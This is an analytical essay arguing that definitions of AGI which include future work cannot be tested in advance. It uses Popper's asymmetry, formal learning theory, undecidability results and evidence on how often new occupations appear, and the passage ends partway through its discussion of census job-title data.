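# Why a definition of general AI that covers all future work cannot be tested in advance, and what could replace it

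## What general AI is defined as, and where the future enters the definition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that can do a broad range of tasks at or above the human level. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow systems such as chess programs, which can beat every human player but do nothing else. Researchers disagree about how broad the range must be, which humans set the level, and how to tell whether a system has reached it.

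Mark Gubrud gave an early definition in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. According to METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, he meant machines usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. According to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, the researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised the term from 2002. Goertzel wanted systems that could also master kinds of problem they "didn't know about at the time of their creation". His definition refers openly to the future, but in most later definitions any such reference is harder to see.

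### Two readings of the charter

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave the definition at the centre of the dispute in its 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Another common definition requires a system to do everything the human mind can do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) collects and criticises several definitions, including his.

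Work gains and loses value over time, and OpenAI put no date on "economically valuable", so the phrase has two readings. It may mean work that was valuable at a stated date, say 2018 or 2026, or whatever work is valuable when someone applies the definition, now or later. Nothing else in the charter shows which is meant, so neither reading can be attributed to OpenAI. The second is easiest to find among critics. Goldfeder and colleagues complain that an evaluator would face an "ever growing set of tasks", and Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, objects that people would move to new work.

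Farm machinery illustrates the case for each reading. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, and machines now do most of what they did. Yet it would be odd to claim that tractors outperform humans at most valuable work, because farming is now a small part of the economy. That favours judging a technology after the economy has adjusted. But someone in 1800 who wanted to know how much farm machines would matter would be badly misled by learning only their share of the economy in 2025, which is tiny. Under the adjusted measure, a system that had taken over every desk job could also fail the test, because if AI made all desk work nearly free, most of the remaining value might lie in manual work.

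A *fixed-date definition* of AGI requires only tasks that exist at a stated date. An *open-ended definition* also requires work that will arise after the system is judged. Suppose that in 2026 a system does every job people are then paid to do, and does each one better than the people who hold it. In 2045 a new job appears, and the system is bad at it. Under a fixed-date definition set at 2026, the system was AGI in 2026 and the new job changes nothing. Under an open-ended definition that requires every job, anyone who called the system AGI in 2026 was mistaken, though they could not have known it.

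The charter fits this example imperfectly, for two reasons. First, OpenAI wrote "most", so a single new job could not change whether a system counts as AGI; new work would have to grow into a large part of the economy. Second, a reader could apply the reading that includes later work afresh each year, so a system might count as AGI in 2026 but not in 2045. The 2026 judgement depends on later work only if AGI is supposed to be a lasting property, which a system keeps whatever new occupations appear.

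The word "can" gives Hassabis's formula another way to include future work, even though the formula doesn't mention time. A person in 2026 could learn a job from 2045 if somebody were there to teach it. If "can do" includes abilities that nobody has yet had occasion to use, the formula covers work that does not exist yet.

### The laboratories' wording in late 2026

OpenAI has not added a date to the definition since 2018. It has also described the same goal in other words. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", wording that Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, dates to February 2023 and contrasts with the economic definition. In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman restated the company's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but did not define AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*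 (2026) summarized the change as less about AGI and more about power.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) takes these remarks as a sign that AGI is now a marketing term. An OpenAI essay of 30 November discussed superintelligence and limits on how far it may exceed people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company wants to base thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Evaluators can compute perplexity on the day a model is finished, but it does not measure performance in any present or future job.

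Google DeepMind's most developed definition is still the one in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which grades systems by performance and generality. Its levels run from "Emerging", roughly the standard of an unskilled person, to "Superhuman", better than every skilled person. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* points out that the paper doesn't specify which tasks an evaluator should use or how many, so this scheme too could use either a list of tasks fixed at a certain date or one that admits new tasks. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, avoids the term and writes of "powerful AI". His examples of what it could do, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels, are all kinds of work that people already recognise, so his description is closer to a fixed-date definition than the others are.

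### Vague, untestable, impossible or merely demanding

Critics of these definitions make four complaints that are easy to confuse, and a repair for one may leave the rest untouched.

A definition is vague if people who agree on all the facts about a system can still disagree about whether it qualifies. The policy researcher Helen Toner gives the example of three people discussing AGI, where one means an existing chatbot with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call the result an "illusion of consensus" and add that underspecified goals lead to claims nobody can refute. The same criticism applies to the charter, even with a date attached. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study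 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that it is unclear which tasks qualify and that "most" could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, published two weeks after the Astra launch, includes both a Google vice president who believes AGI arrived with the first large language models and Goertzel, who finds that Astra still lacks a creative spark.

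More careful wording can fix a vague definition, but not an untestable one, where nobody can gather the evidence that would settle whether a system meets it. For example, "outperforms humans at every job that anyone will be paid to do before 2100" is fairly exact, yet no examiner could apply it in 2026. Goldfeder and colleagues find the same fault in the definition from OpenAI's charter, which they mark "not assessable" because the number of tasks keeps growing. Their table also shows how easily this objection can be confused with others. It lists the charter's wording a second time, credited to Morris and colleagues, and marks it "not consistent" because economically valuable tasks are only a subset of all tasks and so not truly general. They do warn that some definitions fail for several reasons and that they list only one for each. But fixing the set of tasks at a given date would answer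 only the objection that the tasks keep growing, not the objection that they are a subset.

Some critics go further and argue that no system could ever meet the standard. Goldfeder and colleagues make this argument against Legg and Marcus Hutter, who described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments and included every environment a computer could simulate. A system has a finite amount of energy, *E*, to spend on learning. If it divides *E* evenly among *n* tasks, each receives *E*/*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows without limit. A specialist that spends the same energy on a finite set of tasks will do better at them. This argument has some force against a claim about all computable tasks, but it does not apply to the charter, because the jobs in an economy are finite in number at any date and share skills, so what a system learns for one helps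 with another. Togelius reaches a similar conclusion about the economic definition by arguing from the history of work. In any case, being impossible to meet is a different fault from being untestable, because a proof that nothing could meet a definition would show that every system fails it.

Other definitions are demanding but can be tested. METR uses "AGI" for AI that can take over the great bulk of non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even in complicated projects that last months. To test a system against a list of such work as it stands in 2026, an examiner would have to hire experts for comparison and wait months for some of the results. This would be very expensive, but the examiner could finish. Some forecasting models set a higher bar and require a system to match the best professionals instead of typical ones. That makes success rarer, but the examiner would still run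 much the same kind of test.

In the example of the 2045 job, the only problem in 2026 is that nobody can yet test the system on that job. Everyone may agree on what "job" means, the system might already be capable of doing the new job, and the job need not be hard.

### Three kinds of definition, and who needs to check them

What counts as evidence for general AI depends on what the definition refers to. *AGI is not a milestone*, an AI Snake Oil essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, sorts definitions by whether they refer to a system's impact on the world, its internal workings, or its behaviour in controlled settings.

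Definitions by impact include "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, and a proposal to recognise AGI by a 10 percent rate of world economic growth. Anyone with good statistics could check the growth rate, but only after the growth had happened. Definitions by internal workings require a system to understand causes, reason or have experiences as people do. There is no agreed way to detect these things, and programs have passed behavioural tests used in their place, such as the Turing test, without settling the question. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reports that Morris and colleagues left internal processes out of their levels because researchers can observe what a system accomplishes far more easily than how it does so.

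Behaviour in tests is the easiest of the three to check and the most common basis for a definition. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, defined AGI in 2025 as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided cognition into ten domains, adapted tests that psychologists use on people, and scored GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent. Such a score is available as soon as the tests are over, but it covers only the tasks in the tests. A developer can also train a system to do well on those tasks without making it more useful elsewhere.

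The charter's definition does not fit clearly into any one of these classes. AI Snake Oil treats it as a definition by impact and calls it a category error to test in a laboratory whether a system outperforms people at their jobs, since that depends on how society chooses to use the system. Sarma and colleagues adopt similar wording for their own study and take it to be about measurable task performance. If AGI is defined by impact, the system of 2026 does not qualify until employers use it across the economy, even if no new occupation ever appears. If AGI is defined by task performance, the system qualifies once the comparisons with human workers are in, unless the definition is open-ended, in which case the new work must exist first. A definition can require waiting both for employers to adopt the system and for new work to appear.

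The definition of AGI matters outside universities because people have written the term into agreements, policies and plans. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft once gave AGI legal consequences, though Brockman now says it no longer triggers anything. Some government strategies refer to AGI, and the computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation fitting all of its definitions is "simply impossible".

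Forecasts also change with the wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In policy exercises held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how long they thought they had to prepare.

One promise in OpenAI's charter depends on which definition is used. OpenAI undertook to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The typical trigger was to be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Under a fixed-date definition, the parties could estimate those odds and, two years later, check the rival's system against the list. Under an open-ended definition, they could still guess at the odds, but they could not confirm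 after two years that the rival had succeeded.

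## What finite evidence can settle about an unlimited set of tasks

If OpenAI and a rival project disagreed about whether the rival had built AGI, they might be disagreeing about what the word means or about what the rival's system can do. Tests can help resolve only the second disagreement. A definition of AGI is a decision about how to use a term. People may find it vague, useless or far from ordinary usage, but it isn't true or false, whereas the claim that a given system satisfies it can be. People who complain that "AGI" is an unfalsifiable concept overlook this difference. Nobody can falsify the concept of a mammal either, but we can use evidence to test whether whales are mammals.

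How much evidence a claim about general AI needs depends on its logical form. The claim that some system will meet a definition by 2030 needs only one example by that date. The claim that a particular system meets the definition may need a result for every task the definition covers, and if the definition is open-ended, that testing could never be finished.

### Popper's asymmetry

The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that observations can disprove a universal claim but cannot prove it. A single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it. The reverse is true of claims of existence. One unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, while a failed search proves little, since there could be a unicorn somewhere else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses these examples to explain why he rejected the view that only verifiable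 statements are meaningful. That view would count "unicorns exist" as meaningful, but not "all swans are white" or most scientific laws.

If an open-ended definition requires every job, the claim that a system satisfies it has the same form as the claim that all swans are white. A system that does every job existing in 2026 would still fail the definition if it did one job of 2045 badly. As Popper acknowledged, refutation is less certain in practice than in logic, because someone has to accept the report of the failure, and the report may be wrong. The system may have had a broken tool or unclear instructions, or the examiner may have marked a good answer as bad.

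Popper also distinguished universal statements about an unlimited class from those about a finite class that belongs to a particular time and place. According to *Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality* (2015), he held that the finite kind are strictly speaking singular statements. For example, "Every coin in this drawer is silver" is shorthand for one statement about each coin. Both kinds have the same form in formal logic, and Popper thought this was why the logical empiricists, whom he was arguing against, overlooked the distinction. A claim about every job that exists in 2026 is of the finite kind, but a claim about every job there will ever be is about an unlimited class.

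### Six claims about an endless series of tasks

Few definitions of AGI simply say "every task", so the swan example is not enough. Formal learning theory covers more complicated claims. This branch of philosophy and computer science grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s, and Kevin Kelly and others later developed it into a theory of scientific method. Its central question is which methods will lead an inquirer to the truth, whatever the truth turns out to be. The definitions below adapt those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, revised June 2026).

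Suppose an examiner gives one fixed system an endless series of tasks and writes down 1 for each pass and 0 for each failure. The complete record is an infinite string of 1s and 0s, but the examiner only ever has a finite beginning of it. A claim is *verifiable* if, whenever it is true, the examiner will eventually have enough results to know that it is true under every possible continuation of the record. A claim is *refutable* if, whenever it is false, the examiner will eventually have enough results to know that it is false under every possible continuation. Whether a claim is verifiable or refutable depends on what the examiner already knows, since background knowledge may rule out some continuations.

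| Claim about the system | If true, can finite evidence prove it? | If false, can finite evidence disprove it? |
|---|---|---|
| It passes every task | No | Yes |
| It fails some task | Yes | No |
| It passes most tasks in the long run | No | No |
| It can learn every task, given enough training | No | No |
| The same, with training capped at three months per task | No | Yes |
| It passes every task that arises in the next 50 years | Yes, but only after 50 years | Yes, at the first failure |

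A system that has passed a million tasks could still fail the next one, so no number of passes can prove that it passes every task. If it does not pass every task, a failure will appear somewhere in the record, and no later result can remove it. The claim that there must be some job the system cannot do may therefore be proved on any day, but testing can never disprove it.

"Passes most tasks" is easier for a system to satisfy than "passes every task", but harder to test. As a claim about the long run, it means that the share of tasks passed settles at some value above one half. Results on the first tasks, however many there are, do not affect that value. After 1,000 passes in a row, 1,001 failures in a row would bring the share below one half, and if the failures continued, it would fall towards zero. Endless success could likewise follow a bad start. Because the claim allows exceptions,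 even a thousand failures do not refute it, whereas a single failure refutes "passes every task". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, the claim that all but finitely many swans are white. Someone who holds this claim until the evidence contradicts it will never give it up, since every black swan could be one of the permitted exceptions.

If a definition requires a system to pass "most" tasks, an examiner could answer yes whenever the system has passed more than half of the tasks so far, and no otherwise. If the share of passes settles at any value other than one half, this rule will eventually give the right answer and keep giving it. But the share might never settle. If one pass is followed by 10 failures, then 100 passes, then 1,000 failures, and so on, the share swings between roughly 9 and 91 percent forever, and the examiner's answer keeps changing. This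 could happen if new occupations arrived in ever larger waves that were alternately easy and hard for the system. A random sample from a fixed population of tasks would support firmer conclusions, but no sample drawn in 2026 can include work that does not exist yet.

OpenAI's charter makes this kind of claim if "most" includes future work and AGI is meant to be a lasting property. Hassabis's definition is close to the next claim in the table if "can do" includes anything a system could learn to do.

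The claim that a system can learn every task, given enough training, sets no limit on the number of tasks or the amount of training. No finite set of test results can prove the claim, because the next task might be one the system cannot learn. Failures cannot disprove it either, because a system that has not learned a task after 40 months of training might still succeed in the 41st.

When a system can keep learning, no rule for judging whether it will eventually learn every task is certain to reach the right answer, even in the long run. For any rule an examiner uses to answer yes or no as results come in, there could be a system that fails at one task until the examiner answers no, then learns it, fails at the next task until the examiner answers no again, then learns that one, and so on. If the examiner answers no every time, the system learns every task, but the examiner never settles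 on yes. If at some point the examiner stops answering no, the system fails at the current task forever, but the examiner never settles on no.

Limiting training time solves part of this problem. If the system has three months to learn each task, it will pass or fail each one by a known date, and one failure refutes the claim. But the limit changes what "general" means, and whoever chooses it decides part of the new meaning. A system that needed six months to learn surgery would fail, even though people need years. The examiner must also start each task with a fresh copy of the system, or the claim will be about a different system every time.

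"Passes every task that arises in the next 50 years" is the only claim in the table that evidence could either prove or disprove. It covers a finite number of tasks, so like the claim about the coins in the drawer, it amounts to one statement about each item. A failure could disprove it in the first week, but for a system finished in 2026, proof could not come before 2076, and someone would have to keep the system working until then. The claim is verifiable only in the sense that proof would eventually arrive if it were true. Even then, it would help a regulator or company that has to act in 2026 no more than the claim about all tasks forever.

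### Majumdar's theorems on generality

Other arguments concern the weights that tasks carry in a test, and whether a computer could certify AGI at all. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) treats AGI as a relation, written AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*), between a system *A* and four other things: a family of tasks *T*, a task distribution *μ* (the weight that each task carries), a measure of performance *Π*, and a budget *B* that limits computing power, memory, time and the use of tools. Nine axioms state what the system must achieve. The axiom of breadth, which matters most here, requires that a task drawn at random according to *μ* have a probability of at least 1 − *δ* of being one on which the system performs well enough. Here *δ* is the failure rate that the definition tolerates.

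Majumdar concludes from this that nobody can say whether a system is general without naming a task distribution. The proof moves all the weight from a task the system does well to one it does badly, which changes the verdict. A single task can't test breadth, so the proof establishes little about reasonable distributions. The conclusion is still plausible. In the farming example, the same machines do most of the work by the weights of 1800 and very little of it by the weights of 2025. One way to avoid choosing weights is to require good average performance under every possible distribution. A related theorem shows that this amounts to requiring good performance on every task, because the worst distribution puts all its weight on the system's worst task.

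The paper's fragility theorem bears more directly on future work. Suppose a system meets the breadth axiom but fails at some task. Moving a large enough share *η* of the total weight onto that task disqualifies the system. The theorem requires *η* to be larger than the tolerated failure rate *δ*, although Majumdar infers from it that "arbitrarily small" shifts in the distribution can destroy generality. If the system's present failure rate is *f*, its failure rate after the shift is (1 − *η*)*f* + *η*, which exceeds *δ* only if *η* is greater than (*δ* − *f*)/(1 − *f*).

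If the definition tolerates failure on 5 percent of tasks and the system fails on 1 percent, the system stops meeting the definition only after a little over 4 percent of all work moves to tasks it cannot do. If it already fails on 4.9 percent, a shift of about 0.1 percent is enough. An arbitrarily small shift is enough only if the system is exactly at the limit. If the standard is "most" tasks, a system that fails on 10 percent of today's work still meets it until about 44 percent of work has moved to tasks it cannot do. A definition that says "most" therefore withstands much more new work than one that says "nearly all". A theorem on robustness contains a similar error, because any chance of a drop in performance counts as a breach of a guarantee that explicitly tolerates some drops.

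Majumdar also argues that no examiner who sees a finite sample of tasks can reach the right verdict for every possible distribution. The proof compares a distribution in which a task the system fails never appears with one in which it appears slightly more often than the definition tolerates. If the tolerated rate is 5 percent and the actual rate is 6 percent, an examiner who draws 100 tasks will miss the failing task only about 0.2 percent of the time, so a sample of that size is usually enough to tell the two cases apart. It is harder to tell whether a system's failure rate is just above or just below the limit, as in any examination. The argument also assumes that the examiner can draw tasks from the distribution, which nobody can do in 2026 for the work of 2045.

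### Whether undecidability matters in practice

The paper's broadest conclusion is that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI for all systems, even when the tasks and their weights are fixed. This relies on a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 about properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program, from its code, whether it has the property.

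This case shows why the theorem holds. Suppose someone had a perfect AGI checker. Take any program *P*, and build a system that first runs *P* and, if *P* ever finishes, then behaves exactly like a known AGI. This system is an AGI if and only if *P* finishes, because otherwise it never gets past running *P*. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

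The construction requires a system that might run forever without anyone being able to tell. But Majumdar's systems have a budget, and one that has not answered when its time is up has failed, which a clock is enough to establish. An appendix to the paper makes Rice's theorem appear to apply by treating a system that exceeds its budget as a computation that never ends. The proof fails without this step. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) notes that for programs with a limit on both running time and memory, a procedure can decide such properties by checking every possibility. Engineers use the same idea to check hardware and software.

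Undecidability returns if the list of tasks has no end, even when the system always finishes each one. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) studies a large class of functions whose programs always stop. Rice's theorem is false for this class, and *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) works out exactly which of their properties a procedure can decide. But no procedure can decide for every such function whether it ever produces a zero. If a zero stands for a failed task, then no procedure can decide for every such system whether it ever fails. A search through the tasks will find a failure if there is one and will otherwise go on forever. Reading the code instead of watching the system therefore cannot, in general, avoid the asymmetry that Popper described.

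Even then, the theorem rules out only a procedure that works for all programs, and an examiner usually has one system to judge. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether a machine's traits are decidable, and allows that a proof may well be possible for particular systems and traits.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) is less optimistic in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper is about whether a system is safe, but its reasoning also applies to whether a system is general. Melo and colleagues had argued in 2025 that undecidability disappears if developers build only finite systems that are certain to stop. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that a procedure can in principle check one fixed, finite system, but objects that the check may take far too long and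 that a certificate for one version of a system does not extend to the system after it modifies itself.

The objection about time is serious for anyone who wants a guarantee about every possible input. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10<sup>470</sup> different strings of 100 words, too many for any computer to try. But employers don't ask for such guarantees. To find out whether a system can do an accountant's job, an examiner would give it a few months of the work and compare its results with those of accountants. The objection about self-modification is stronger, because a system that learned new occupations for 20 years would no longer be the one that passed in 2026. The examiner could test the later version once it existed, but could not certify it in advance.

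### What the examiner lacks

Two imaginary cases show the difference between the mathematical obstacle and the practical one. In the first, the examiner has a complete description of the jobs of 2045, along with the materials, the tools and experienced people to mark the results. The examiner can run the system and reach a verdict within months or years, and Rice's theorem does not prevent this. In the second, the examiner has a hypothetical computer that can determine whether any program will ever stop, but has no information about the jobs of 2045. The computer doesn't help, because the examiner cannot state the question it should answer.

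For a judgement made in 2026, the main obstacle is that the tasks are not yet available. Their infinite number matters less, because the claim about the next 50 years involves no infinity and is just as impossible to confirm in advance. Better information about future work would make that claim easier to test, whereas no such information would help if undecidability were the main problem. Popper argued on separate grounds, however, that nobody can foresee the growth of knowledge.

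### Unverifiable claims that people accept anyway

Scientists accept many universal claims that are unverifiable in the technical sense, and such claims can still have a great deal of evidence behind them. Particle physicists hold that electric charge is conserved in every reaction, including those that have not happened yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one can reach the conservation laws of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, by adopting the laws that permit every reaction seen so far and exclude as many other reactions as possible. Physicists rely on these laws even though the next experiment could overturn them.

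Learning theory also offers an argument against waiting for proof. An ornithologist who says "all ravens are black" after seeing one black raven, and withdraws the claim if a raven of another colour turns up, will end with the right answer either way. One who refuses to go beyond the evidence will never answer the question if all ravens are black. By the same reasoning, an examiner could call a system general for as long as it passes every test, and retract at the first failure. The examiner would settle on the truth after at most one change of mind, but would never know that a verdict of "general" was final. Such a provisional verdict would be good enough for a scientific paper, though perhaps not for an irreversible decision.

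A puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows a weakness in the comparison with physics. An emerald is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every green emerald seen before that date fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Similarly, a perfect record up to 2026 fits both "this system passes every task" and "this system passes every task that arises before 2045 and fails the later ones". Learning theorists prefer the simpler claim because a person who starts from it needs at most one change of mind to reach the truth. That is a reason to choose one method of inquiry over another, but it does not make failure in 2045 improbable. The preference also depends on which sequences of observations are possible, and in some versions of the puzzle the same reasoning favours "grue".

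Nobody has reason to expect emeralds to change colour on a given date, but there is reason to expect future work to differ from the work a system has been tested on. If employers go on hiring people mainly for what machines do badly, as Togelius expects, new occupations will tend to appear where the system is weak. The tasks of 2045 would then differ systematically from those it has passed, and passing more existing tasks would be little evidence that it could do them. A physicist who extends a conservation law to new reactions can rely on a well-tested theory in which all particles of one type are alike. Anyone who calls a 2026 system AGI in the open-ended sense relies on a corresponding premise about work, a *bridging assumption* that results on tested tasks carry over to untested ones. They need grounds for that assumption other than the system's results on existing work.

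## Why future work cannot be listed in advance

Popper's argument about the growth of knowledge implies that nobody in 2026 can know what all the jobs of 2045 will be. An examiner who did know would not need a bridging assumption.

### Popper's argument and the wheel

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper attacked "historicism", his name for theories, Marx's above all, that claim to predict the course of history from laws of development. In a 1957 preface he condensed his argument into five steps, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore fails.

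Applied to work, the argument needs only three steps:

1. What people know strongly influences what work they do for pay.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, everything that people will come to know.
3. So nobody can predict every kind of work that people will do for pay.

Few would dispute the first premise. For example, nobody could have worked as a radiographer before the discovery of X-rays. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, uses Thomas Malthus to illustrate how the premises lead to the conclusion. Malthus predicted mass starvation from the population trends and limited resources of his day, but he could not account for what people would later learn about producing food.

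Popper found the second premise convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who could state next year's discovery and give the evidence for it would already have made the discovery. He admitted that this was not a logical proof, but said he had one, which he published in 1982. It concludes that no predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. One predictor can still predict another's results, as when a fast computer predicts what a slow one running the same program will print, but humanity as a whole has no faster copy of itself to make such predictions.

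The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981). Suppose someone in the Stone Age predicts that a neighbour will invent the wheel within ten years. When asked what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, a hub, spokes and an axle. As The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* explains, making the prediction amounts to inventing the wheel. Before the wheel existed, nobody could have predicted the job of wheelwright in any detail either.

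Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second premise is true only by definition, because Popper counts as future knowledge only what nobody knows yet. A professor could likewise tell a class that they can't answer the questions to which they don't know the answers, but this wouldn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The objection works against Popper's claim to have refuted historicism by logic alone. It does little to weaken the argument about work, which needs only the further premise that people will keep learning things nobody anticipated. The historical record strongly supports that premise, and the objector would also expect it to hold.

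People can also sometimes foresee a discovery in outline. At the start of the twentieth century, some predicted television without knowing how to build a set. An outline may be enough for a forecast, but a test needs more detail. Someone who expected television in 1905 might have guessed that people would one day repair the sets. They could not have tested an apprentice's repair skills, because that would have required a set with a fault and somebody who knew how to fix it.

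According to Popper, his argument rules out predicting developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them. Economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. They can reasonably expect, for example, that an older population will employ more nurses. But nobody can know that a list of future jobs is complete. A definition that requires AI to do every future job needs a complete list, though one that requires most of them might need only a partial list if the predictable jobs turned out to make up more than half of all work.

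MacIntyre described four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. Besides new knowledge, *Notes on After Virtue* (2025), a reader's summary of his book, lists people's own future actions, the game-like character of social life, and pure accident. All four affect occupations. For example, fraud investigators have to learn new work whenever fraudsters find a new method, and fraudsters look for methods that investigators don't expect. MacIntyre also accepted that much of life is predictable because of schedules, statistical regularities, the regularity of nature, and social causes such as the effect of status on opportunity. These help more in forecasting how many people will work in health care than in forecasting what they will do there.

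MacIntyre had earlier made a broader claim in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), that attempts at scientific explanation in the social sciences are bound to fail because human affairs lack the right kind of predictability. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this position, which would leave no social science at all. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of MacIntyre's position but thought the argument did not need to rely on unpredictability. In Taylor's view, many human events are unpredictable because they consist partly in how people interpret themselves.

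Taylor's point creates a separate difficulty for listing future jobs. Whether mentoring, coaching and counselling are one occupation or three depends partly on what the people doing them think they are doing, so even someone who could watch a film of people working in 2045 might not know how many occupations it showed.

### Uses that nobody can pick out beforehand

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman make a related argument about the uses of things in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). It relies on the idea of an affordance, something that an object or situation allows a creature to do, given the creature's goals. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scratch a name into wet cement. These uses have no natural order and no fixed number, and nobody can deduce one from another. Roli and colleagues conclude that no algorithm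 can list all the uses of an object. They also conclude that no purely algorithmic system can be a general intelligence, because it can work only with possibilities that somebody defined for it beforehand, whereas living things find new ones.

The argument supports only the narrower claim that no one can pick out the valuable uses beforehand. A simple program could print every possible string of English words, starting with the shortest, and would eventually print any use that a person can describe. But its output would not show which descriptions were true, or which uses anybody would pay for. This is still a problem for a list of future jobs, because a job can depend on a use that nobody picked out beforehand. For example, engineers built the Global Positioning System for the American military, and driving for a ride-hailing app is one of the jobs that later came to depend on it.

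The conclusion about general intelligence is harder to accept, because people cannot list all the uses of a screwdriver either, yet they find one when they need it. Examiners can test whether an AI system can do the same by giving it individual problems, such as a door that keeps swinging shut, without having a full list of uses.

### Unpredictable jobs and familiar abilities

One could object that the unpredictability of future jobs doesn't matter for AGI, because the abilities those jobs require may be familiar even if the details are not. Families moved from farms to factories, and later from factories to offices, with much the same brains. Paid work in 2045 will also have to be something that people can learn with brains like today's. A system with every human ability, including the ability to learn, could therefore learn that work too, and nobody would need to list the jobs in advance.

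Occupational analysts already work on a similar assumption. They rate the occupations in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, on a common list of 52 abilities, including oral comprehension, memorization and finger dexterity. They can rate a new occupation on the same list when it is added.

*AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* offers another reason to expect abilities to carry over. Its author concedes that general intelligence may be a mirage as a scientific goal, but thinks it makes sense as a product, like the word processor. Word processing once took an enormous amount of specialised labour, and a single kind of program took over enough of it to change office work radically. The author expects something similar with AGI because many intellectual tasks seem to come bundled together. This view concerns the tasks that human intelligence does now, so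 it fits a fixed-date definition best. But if tasks do come in bundles, a system good at the work of 2026 will probably be good at some later work too.

This depends on how well anyone can describe the abilities involved. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* argues that nobody in AI has properly characterised even present-day work. The researchers, economists and founders consulted for it expected the AI systems of early 2025 to struggle with managing complexity, monitoring their own progress, learning on the job, judgement and creativity, among other things. Such a list comes from existing jobs and from the weaknesses of systems at one time, so it may not cover what later jobs will need.

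The names of abilities are also very broad. In the same list, "judgement" includes choosing which line of research to follow and knowing when to push back in a negotiation. A person who is good at one may well be good at the other, but a machine might be excellent at the first and very bad at the second. A new job can also require familiar abilities in an unfamiliar combination. Air traffic control requires sight, speech, memory and attention, all of which people had in 1800. Testing each of these separately would be a poor way to find out who could guide forty aircraft an hour to land in fog. Today, many trainees who pass the selection tests still fail the training.

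So a bridging assumption is still needed, but the objection makes it easier to study. Researchers can measure how well scores on separate abilities predict success in existing jobs. They would then have to assume that the relationship will also hold for jobs that don't exist yet.

### Eighty years of new job titles

American census records give a rough idea of how quickly new work arrives. Census Bureau clerks use an index of about 30,000 job titles to sort people's descriptions of their jobs into occupations. In *New Frontiers* (2024), the economists David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller compared successive editions of this index to find new titles. They estimated that roughly 60 percent of employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. They had to estimate this from the proportion of titles within each occupation that were new, because the published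 census figures give the number of workers in each occupation but not under each title.

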